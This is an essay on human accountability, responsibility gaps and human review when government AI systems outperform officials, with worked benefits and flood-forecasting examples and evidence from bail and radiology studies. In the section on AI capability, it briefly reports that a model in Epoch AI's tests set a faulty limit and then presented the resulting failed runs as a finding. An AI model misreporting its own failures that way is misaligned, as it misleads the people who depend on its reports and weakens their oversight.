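# Human accountability and integrity in government when AI outperforms people

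## What accountability means and where AI now outperforms officials

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which families a social worker visits and what citizens hear when they ask about a rule. Much of that software only applies written rules quickly. Newer AI systems do some intellectual work better than trained people, so officials who rely on them may sign decisions that they could not have reached alone and cannot easily check. Whether anyone can still answer for such a decision depends a good deal on what "answer for" means.

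### The parts of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to declare what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Today authorities account to citizens instead, and the word's meaning has become so broad that "accountable" is often just a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defined accountability more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

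The actor can be one official or a whole agency. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal, or sometimes a journalist. Forums judge by different standards, so an agency can satisfy one and fail another. A court asks whether refusing a benefit was lawful, while an auditor may ask whether the program wasted money.

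In this sense, the actor must explain its conduct to a particular forum. Bovens therefore distinguishes accountability from transparency. An agency that publishes the source code of its benefits software is transparent, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to defend the code to anyone else. The forum must also be able to question the explanation and then approve or condemn the conduct.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that without the possibility of a sanction the actor is merely supplying information. The forum need not impose the sanction. Consequences include not only fines and resignations but also bad publicity and the forum's power to block or amend the decision. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose consequences themselves. They expose a failing, and parliament then presses the minister,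 who presses the agency.

Accountability in this sense concerns past actions, and it is only one form of control. An official who can switch a system off controls it, but becomes accountable for it when someone can ask them why it was on.

In a large organization the forum often struggles to find the right actor, because many people shaped the decision and some of them have left. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organization itself to account, or the person at the top, or every member for what the organization did, or each person for their own contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach morally the most adequate. It is also the hardest for the forum, which has to reconstruct who did what, and software makes that harder by adding programmers, data suppliers and contractors to the people involved.

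### Responsibility and integrity

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of part of a forum's work as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Responsibility has several senses, and a different person may be responsible in each. Suppose a contractor's programmer mistypes an income limit, and an agency refuses several hundred eligible claimants. Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the harm, which includes the programmer's mistake. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could control. It might fall on a manager who cancelled the testing to meet a deadline. Legal responsibility is set by law and typically falls on the agency, even if nobody there deserves blame. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a post. The head of the eligibility department had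 a duty to get these decisions right before anything went wrong.

A machine can cause harm, but whether it can also be responsible for that harm is disputed. When a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Integrity, unlike accountability, means using an office for its public purpose and within its rules, even when an official could gain by breaking them unnoticed. In a later paper, Bovens separated the study of how officials behave from the study of the arrangements through which a forum can call them to account. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced proceedings in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and the publicity wrecked her public image and career. She was held to account, whatever one concludes about her conduct. An official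 can give a complete account of a corrupt act, accept the penalty, and so be fully accountable while having no integrity. A caseworker whose office is never audited may decide every claim honestly for thirty years and never answer to anyone. So software that cannot take a bribe might remove some opportunities for corruption and still leave a forum with nobody to question.

### One benefits claim, three arrangements

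Discussions of human oversight usually sort arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of machine decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) draws another useful distinction, between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. A system may do the first two and leave the rest to an official, or it may do all four.

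Suppose a man who works irregular warehouse shifts applies for income support. The agency's system extracts his earnings from his payslips, projects his yearly income from one unusually busy month, and places him over the income limit, even though he is eligible.

With a human in the loop, the system recommends refusal and a caseworker has to approve it before the letter goes out. As the reviewer, she checks the system's output and can override it with a different decision. At an appeal hearing, she can describe what she looked at and why she accepted the projection. If she approved it without looking, she can answer for that too. She cannot explain why the system projects from a single month, which is for the manager who specified the software or the contractor who wrote it to explain. Her approval is also useful only to the extent that she can catch such errors, and that has to be tested.

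With a human on the loop, the system itself sends the refusal, and a supervisor looks at the cases it flags as unusual, which did not include this one. No person decided the man's claim, so nobody can give a first-hand account of the decision. The supervisor can answer for how she handled the flagged cases, and perhaps for failing to notice that refusals among shift workers had doubled. Whoever set the threshold for flagging can answer for that choice.

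With a human over the loop, a director sets targets, such as payment within five days and wrong refusals below two percent, and reads the figures each quarter. The director can explain why the limit is two percent, which claimants are wrongly refused, and whether the agency met the target. But the director can say nothing about this particular man's case except that he was among the two percent, unless he appeals and somebody reopens the file.

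The agency would normally remain legally answerable in all three cases, and in a parliamentary system the minister would still have to face questions, since a forum can question the organization or its head without first identifying the individual. Consequences also remain possible. But as the official moves further from the case, the explanation becomes less specific, shifting from the man's payslips to error rates and system design. An auditor may well prefer that kind of explanation, though it probably won't satisfy the man at his appeal.

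### Four kinds of system

The discussion so far has not specified the kind of AI system, but in practice the kind matters. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates systems wherever a technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. It identifies five classes, two of which are predictive models that differ in opacity. This section combines those two, leaving four.

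In rule-based software, programmers write the rules. Florida, Texas and California have used such software to determine eligibility for public benefits. When it failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or a policy that the software distorted, and an auditor can in principle find the faulty line. Even rules that are easy to read can cause unintended harm. In an example from the same paper, a rule that refuses anyone unemployed for more than six months may discriminate against women on maternity leave without mentioning sex.

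Predictive models derive their rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical formula simple enough that an auditor can see which factors raise the score. Even experts struggle to understand the inner workings of other predictive models, such as deep neural networks, so auditors have to test them by examining their outputs.

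Government chatbots increasingly run on general-purpose models that an outside company trained on broad data, so the agency controls little of what went into them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A chatbot will also give a fluent explanation of its output on request, but that explanation may not reflect what the output was actually based on.

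Agents carry out long sequences of steps using databases and other software. Estonia is turning Bürokratt, originally a rule-based chatbot, into a system that queries the state's data infrastructure to handle complicated requests. There may be no single moment of decision for a forum to examine. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that officials need ways to monitor and interrupt agents while they run.

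Findings about one kind of AI system often do not apply to another. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that many did not specify the system, opened with the dangers of one kind and then studied another, or drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. Even a sound experiment on caseworkers who review a 1-to-20 risk score does not show how well they would check an agent that has worked through the entire file. A scandal over badly coded rules is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 2026 language model, though it may be good evidence about how agencies respond to complaints.

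### Where AI stands in late 2026

A claim that AI outperforms people has to specify the task, the people being compared, and the standard for doing the task well. A benefits officer does dozens of tasks, such as reading figures off payslips, applying an earnings formula, noticing that an employer's address does not exist, and deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment. An AI system could be better than every officer in the building at applying the formula but no better than a new recruit at judging excuses.

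On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. There is no version a person can read. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the hypothesis is true, but they can't explain why.

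Results on ordinary office work are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that every output would have needed rejection or revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. One of them set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a finding. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead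 Epoch's overall capability index. These results go out of date quickly, and Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the tests because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable answer and on open-ended ones. It relies partly on an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' versions and rejected both. Two papers is a small sample, the graders knew that a machine had done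 the work, and the models were older than the best ones of late 2026.

AI's performance on open-ended tasks is hard to measure. A proof-checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but assessing open-ended work relies on expert opinion, which is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

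None of this evidence concerns public policy, so applying it to government is an inference. The difficulty of assessing value judgments also seems more fundamental than noise. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how many wrongful refusals a society should accept to stop one fraudulent claim, so time will not settle that question as it may settle whether a research finding holds up. An AI system might weigh such things more wisely than a minister does, but there is not yet an agreed way to show it.

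There is little direct evidence about officials' own work, even for the parts that can be checked. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark of professional tasks in law, finance and nine other fields. The benchmark deliberately omits government because its makers chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that no existing evaluation accurately measures what agents can do in administrative tasks. For now, the claim that AI outperforms officials rests mostly on results from other professions.

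## Who can fairly be held responsible for a machine's decision

Suppose the warehouse worker wins his appeal, but only after losing his apartment because the benefit did not arrive. The agency can repay the money, but he may also want to know who was at fault. For some machine decisions, there may be no one at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias set out the standard version of this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from a condition most people accept, that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently in light of them. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, who had too little control, and society bears the loss.

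Ordinary machines rarely raise this difficulty. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what happens. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. In Matthias's example, someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn upset this division, because they get their rules from data and some keep changing those rules while in use. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to its building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had altered its own settings after installation, and the building's operator had no control over it either. Neither meets the condition for blame, which leaves a responsibility gap.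 Matthias adds that statistics do not close the gap, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out a particular error. A director who can tell the warehouse worker only that he was among the two percent has the same problem.

Matthias's argument fits some systems better than others. When a neural network's settings stay fixed after training, an agency can at least test the exact version it will use, so it has less excuse than the elevator's maker had for not knowing how its system would behave. The argument fits AI agents better. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to them on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does.

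Matthias also noticed that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. Any government office using a system that outperforms every available expert is in the same position, because it has no one who can supervise the system.

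### Many hands and four different gaps

Bureaucracies were producing harms without a culprit long before they had AI, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. AI involves more parties in each decision. One agency may collect a citizen's data, another may add to it and a third may act on it, and a person with a wrong record may struggle to find out which agency to approach.

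Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable in group decisions. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that combine their members' judgments on several criteria, as a hiring panel does. They proved that if someone is always responsible for the outcome, and responsibility is never split so that different people answer for different parts, then one member must be deciding everything. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under certain formal conditions. A real department may not meet the conditions of either proof, but Braham and van Hees's result suggests that an agency cannot share a decision widely and also expect one person to be responsible for all of it.

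Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems, and that debates tend to concentrate on one at a time. Matthias described the first, a gap in culpability. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor who relied on a program cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and contractors whose work no forum sees. The last gap, in active responsibility, opens before any harm occurs, when the people who build or run a system do not recognize their duty to prevent harm or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out.

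The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A contractor can be punished without the warehouse worker learning why the agency refused him, and a manager can launch software without testing it even if all its decisions can be explained.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes his argument this way: people can answer for a harm that traces back to them, and if a harm traces back to no one, there is no fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Tigard also thinks existing practices can deal with harms involving machines, for instance by taking measures against designers or users afterward. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects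 that repairing a faulty network after the event does not address the risk its developers took by releasing a product they could not fully understand.

*Find the Gap* partly supports Tigard. People often act without full knowledge or control, and others hold them responsible anyway. If that shortfall were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be little responsibility left among humans. On this view, the practice is justified because it makes people more responsible over time. This is a reason to question officials closely even when their knowledge was incomplete, but a weaker reason to punish them.

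In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) accepts that such gaps may exist but says nobody has specified when they occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, yet she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. Unpredictability does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice, so a gap can exist only where everyone took due care. Königs therefore argues that gaps would not encourage carelessness, since careless people would still face blame.

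Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That is mostly a point about words. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more serious objection to a view like Königs's. Simpson and Müller, who hold that view, compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took all reasonable precautions. But the standards of reasonable care that are settled for bridges are still disputed for AI, and if engineers set them, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect when the public would disagree. Königs's reassurance therefore depends on somebody first deciding what due care requires, such as how much testing an agency must do, and on which claimants, before software may refuse people an income.

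Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning every option leaves a real obligation unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients fails the other, whatever rule she applies. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the psychological consequences. Danaher argues that machines reduce the drawbacks of passing such choices on. He limits the claim to some cases and concedes that some systems make tragic choices harder to bear.

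The argument for excusing people from responsibility for a machine's decision is stronger for a doctor than for the ministry that employs her. A ministry that lets software allocate ventilators has either chosen a rule or chosen not to examine it, and bereaved families can reasonably ask why. The ministry can answer them without blaming the doctor.

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, the duty to give one's reasons to the people affected, which he separates from blame. He thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he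 dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account, which may be only that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was not at fault.

If the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers may all be answerable for what it does. In practice, each can say the others are responsible. Kiener (2025) also develops an account in which people can take responsibility by choosing to, much as they create a permission by consenting. A director who announces that she will answer for a system's refusals gives claimants a named person to question. But her announcement does not make her blameworthy, because blame requires fault. There is also no guarantee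 that anyone will volunteer.

These replies leave a gap in blame only where everyone was careful, and even then somebody may still owe an explanation. This matters a great deal for public accountability, because a forum can question an actor who has done nothing wrong. But questioning is of little use if nobody the forum can summon understood the system or could do anything about it.

### Tracking and tracing

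In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose the same conditions to address all four gaps.

The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In the benefits example, those reasons include the law's aim of supporting people whose income is low over the year. A system that projects a year's income from one busy month does not track that aim, even if it assesses most claimants correctly. The software does not have to contain that aim, because the arrangement can meet the condition if caseworkers reliably catch the system's mistakes about people with irregular earnings.

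The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to know enough about what it can and cannot do, to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and to be able to act on that duty. Suppose a contractor's engineer knows exactly where the benefits system fails but assumes that the agency will answer for it. The agency's director accepts that she must answer for it but believes that it hardly ever fails. Neither of them meets the condition, although together they have everything it requires.

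People who cannot assess a system's judgments may still understand it well enough to be held responsible for its decisions, depending on what they are required to understand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which a system lacks meaningful human control, however intelligent it is, if its behavior does not trace back to human comprehension and acceptance. But a person can comprehend some things about a system without being able to assess its judgments. A hospital manager cannot judge a heart surgeon's technique, yet can know her patients' death rate, which operations she has never attempted and when she ought to stop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask for sufficient knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations, and knowledge like the manager's seems to qualify.

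The comparison with the surgeon holds only as long as somebody can tell good results from bad ones without relying on the system. People can see whether a surgeon's patients survive, and an agency can recheck a random sample of payslips by hand. But if a system advises a government on how far to cut pensions to pay for flood defenses, and its advice is supposed to be wiser than any adviser's, a minister has no comparable record to consult. The minister might know that the system's limits are unknown. That can be enough for blame, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, but it doesn't give the minister control. So a person can probably meet the tracing condition for a superior system only where its results can be checked independently.

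The person held responsible must also be able to act. A statute can require an official to review a system, but if the agency has dismissed everyone who used to decide claims by hand, she may find the system failing and have nothing to replace it with.

### The choice to deploy

When a system outperforms the official who relies on it, a single decision is a poor basis for blaming her, because she could not have done better herself and may have no way to spot the system's mistakes. The choice to use the system is a better basis for blame, since a person can make that choice well without being able to match the system's performance. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and the real problem is whether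 the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think it fair to blame the head of a road safety agency who allows a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behavior.

In the benefits agency, whoever chose the system should be able to show that it does better than the staff on the agency's own claims, not just on the supplier's test. They are also responsible for the aim they set. A system built to minimize overpayments will refuse more eligible people than one built to minimize hardship, yet either could outperform every caseworker at its task. The choice of aim matters more as the system improves, because a better system will also achieve a bad aim more effectively. The same people are responsible for the system's limits, such as whether it may refuse claims or only approve them, and how many successful appeals would make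 the agency switch it off. Keeping the system running is also a choice, and a director who could not have foreseen a fault no longer has that excuse after a hundred appeals about it.

An official who declines to use a better system must defend that choice too. If caseworkers wrongly refuse six percent of eligible claimants and the system would wrongly refuse two percent, a director who keeps the caseworkers has to justify the difference. She may have a good reason, such as that nobody could work out at an appeal why the system refused a claim.

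None of this explains to the warehouse worker why he was refused, but it does identify someone who decided to take that risk with his income.

### Deferring and overruling

Officials will still sometimes disagree with the system. Suppose a regional emergency office uses software to forecast floods. On past nights when the river was high, the software was wrong 4 percent of the time and the duty officers were wrong 10 percent of the time. One evening the software forecasts no flood, but the duty officer expects one, and a care home sits beside the river.

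Suppose she defers to the software, the river floods and two residents drown. She must answer for her reasons for relying on it. Did she know its record, and was the evening like those on which the office had tested it? Did she have information the software lacked, such as a farmer's phone call about a blocked culvert? If her answers are good, she is not to blame, though by Kiener's account she still owes the families an explanation. Citing the software's advice is only part of that explanation. The head of the office must answer for accepting a 4 percent error rate and for having no further precaution at a care home. The supplier must answer for faults it knew about or should have found.

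Suppose she overrules the software and evacuates the home, but the river stays within its banks and a frail resident dies on the bus. She has to explain why she acted against the better forecaster. The farmer's call would be a good reason, but given the record, confidence in her own judgment would be a poor one. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the officers', the software is right and the officer wrong on 9.6 percent of nights (0.96 × 0.10), and the reverse is true on 3.6 percent (0.04 × 0.90). The software is therefore right in about 73 of every 100 disagreements.

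That still leaves the officer right in 27 of them. If the same share holds for evenings like this one, evacuating is the better choice whenever a flood with the residents inside would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as an evacuation, and most people would put it far higher. So she can accept that the software forecasts better than she does and still be right to act against it, because a forecast does not determine how cautious to be. But if the software had weighed the residents' lives against the dangers of moving them and recommended that they stay, overruling it would mean rejecting either its forecast or its weighing of the risks, and she should be able to say which.

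A forum should judge the officer's choice, whether to override or to defer, by what she knew that evening. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes a view of answerability on which people owe others an explanation, and blame depends on how good the explanation is. A death after a reasonable decision does not make the decision worse. A forum may find it easier to blame an override, which has one person's name on it, than a deferral, which looks like following procedure. Officers who notice this will learn to defer even when the farmer has called. A forum can also wrongly blame the nearest official for a fault she had no chance of catching, which makes her what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

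### Answering without fault

Residents can drown even when everyone has taken due care, and governments already have ways to hold somebody accountable when that happens. One is ministerial responsibility, under which a minister answers to parliament for what the department does, including decisions the minister never saw. Politicians accept this duty when they take office, and it applies even if they could not have predicted or assessed any of the software's forecasts. Parliament then has somebody to question who also has the power to suspend the software.

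Strict liability does something similar for compensation. As Kiener explains, it lets the law make people pay for an act, or even convict them of it, whatever they intended or knew. Proving they were careful does not excuse them, whereas someone who is merely answerable can escape blame by showing due care. Strict liability suits opaque systems because the families would not have to prove which engineer should have foreseen the error. Königs points out that it need not be unjust to make those who caused the damage pay for it, even where nobody deserves blame. Punishment is harder to justify this way, because convicting someone publicly declares that they did wrong.

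Requiring payment has limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a company that can easily afford the damages has little incentive to change, and that liability does not reach risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. Liability also works poorly against many small faults, none serious enough for a court. When the defendant is a public agency, taxpayers provide the money, and the people who chose the software may lose nothing. Ministerial responsibility has a similar weakness, because a minister can apologize and resign while the same software, with the same settings, stays in use under the next one. Neither arrangement establishes whether the forecast was one of the unavoidable 4 percent or a sign that somebody had skipped the testing. To find that out, the forum needs people who can check the system's work.

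## Whether human reviewers can check a system that is usually right

An agency can have an official review a system's decisions and change the wrong ones. But reviewers also make mistakes, and they will change some decisions that were right. When a system is nearly always right, it leaves few errors to fix, so reviewers could introduce more errors than they correct.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

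Take a decision with two possible outcomes, such as paying a claim or refusing it, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right. Let *c* be the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The correct decisions after review are the correct outputs she left alone plus the errors she fixed:

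final accuracy = a(1 − w) + c(1 − a)

Without review, accuracy is *a*. Review changes it by *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*, so it helps only if the reviewer fixes more errors than she creates, which means that more than half of her overrides must be right.

Suppose a benefits system decides 1,000 claims and gets 95 percent of them right. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the 50 errors fixes 20, but she cancels that gain if she also overturns 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.1 percent. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, she fixes only 4 of the 10 errors, and overturning 4 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.4 percent, cancels the gain. So a reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct decisions adds about 10 correct decisions to the weaker system's total but removes about 6 from the better system's.

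The limit is much looser if she reviews only cases that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the 95 percent system flags 100 claims as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 it got wrong. She fixes 12 of those 30 and can wrongly overturn up to 12 of the 70 correct decisions, or about 17 percent, without increasing the total number of errors.

| What she reviews | Errors among them | Errors fixed at c = 40% | Correct decisions among them | Limit on w |
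|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims, system 95% accurate | 50 | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| All 1,000 claims, system 99% accurate | 10 | 4 | 990 | 0.4% |
| 100 flagged claims, system 95% accurate | 30 | 12 | 70 | 17% |

Flagging has a price, since 20 of the errors never reach her desk.

The formula counts all errors equally, but people often consider some errors worse than others. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, 95 percent of them correct, and the agency considers refusing an eligible person five times as bad as paying an ineligible one. Each wrongful refusal she fixes then makes up for five mistaken payments, and the limit on *w* rises from 2.1 percent to about 10.5 percent. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and if nobody tells the reviewer what it is, she will apply her own.

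A useful reviewer needs more than skill. If the duty officer in the flood example always substituted her own forecast, she would catch nine in ten of the software's errors but still leave the office worse off, because the software is right in most of their disagreements. She needs a way to tell which disagreements to act on, such as information the software lacks.

### How people have done as reviewers

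In experiments, people have mostly done badly at checking a machine that was better than they were. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In over 95 percent of cases, working together meant that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but it fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the machine, by 0.23.

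That average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, letting a person decide lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people advised by the AI 69 percent. The formula applies because a review is either fake or genuine, and for every 1,000 reviews people overturned 40 more of the AI's correct answers than of its wrong ones. In the same researchers' test with bird pictures, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and people advised by the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

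The AI systems in those experiments are several generations old, and newer models may make different errors. Many of the participants were students or online workers. But if the split holds, better AI will move more tasks to the side where the reviewer does harm.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the same data, which is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 tasks, and nobody told participants which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the pooled results included conditions with such feedback. Humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (0.12) and slightly worse without feedback (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly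 different from zero. No experiment varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Officials often work without feedback too. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal will probably hear about it only if the claimant appeals.

Some of the best evidence from a public office comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, which came to 18 percent overall.

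A judge who overrides the algorithm may be more lenient than its designers, which reflects different values, not a mistake. To separate mistakes from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore use those judges' cases to estimate the missing misconduct rates.

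On average, the judges' choices produced 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better to override it at random. The algorithm only added up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. The comparison is fair because the law there requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Most public decisions have broader aims, so a caseworker who departs from a score may be pursuing a goal the score leaves out.

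The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had no more experience than the rest, and fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the paper it issued, they told the researchers that they gave more weight to matters outside the algorithm, such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious crime. Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, but Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise for this, even with about 600 cases per judge.

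### Radiologists who were usually right

A study of radiologists seems to point the other way. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites it as showing that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American health system, compared radiologists' readings of 32,501 chest scans with the output of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, and published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8 percent of scans. Specialists who examined the disagreements sided with the radiologist in 88.7 percent of them.

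The radiologists were right in about 630 of roughly 700 disagreements and the software in about 80, so the radiologists easily pass the test of being right more than half the time. If both were right whenever they agreed, the radiologists disagreed with only about 0.25 percent of the software's correct readings. That rate is low enough for a reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors to pass the test even with a system that is 99 percent accurate.

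"Overrode" is too strong a word, though, because the radiologists were interpreting the scans themselves, with the software as an aid. A disagreement means that the two readings differed, not necessarily that a radiologist considered the software's answer and rejected it. The specialists examined only the disagreements, so clots missed by both the radiologists and the software would not have been found. Deciding who was right was also a matter of opinion. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, a report on an earlier conference presentation of the same scans, gives the radiologists' share as 77 percent. Either figure means that the radiologists improved on the software.

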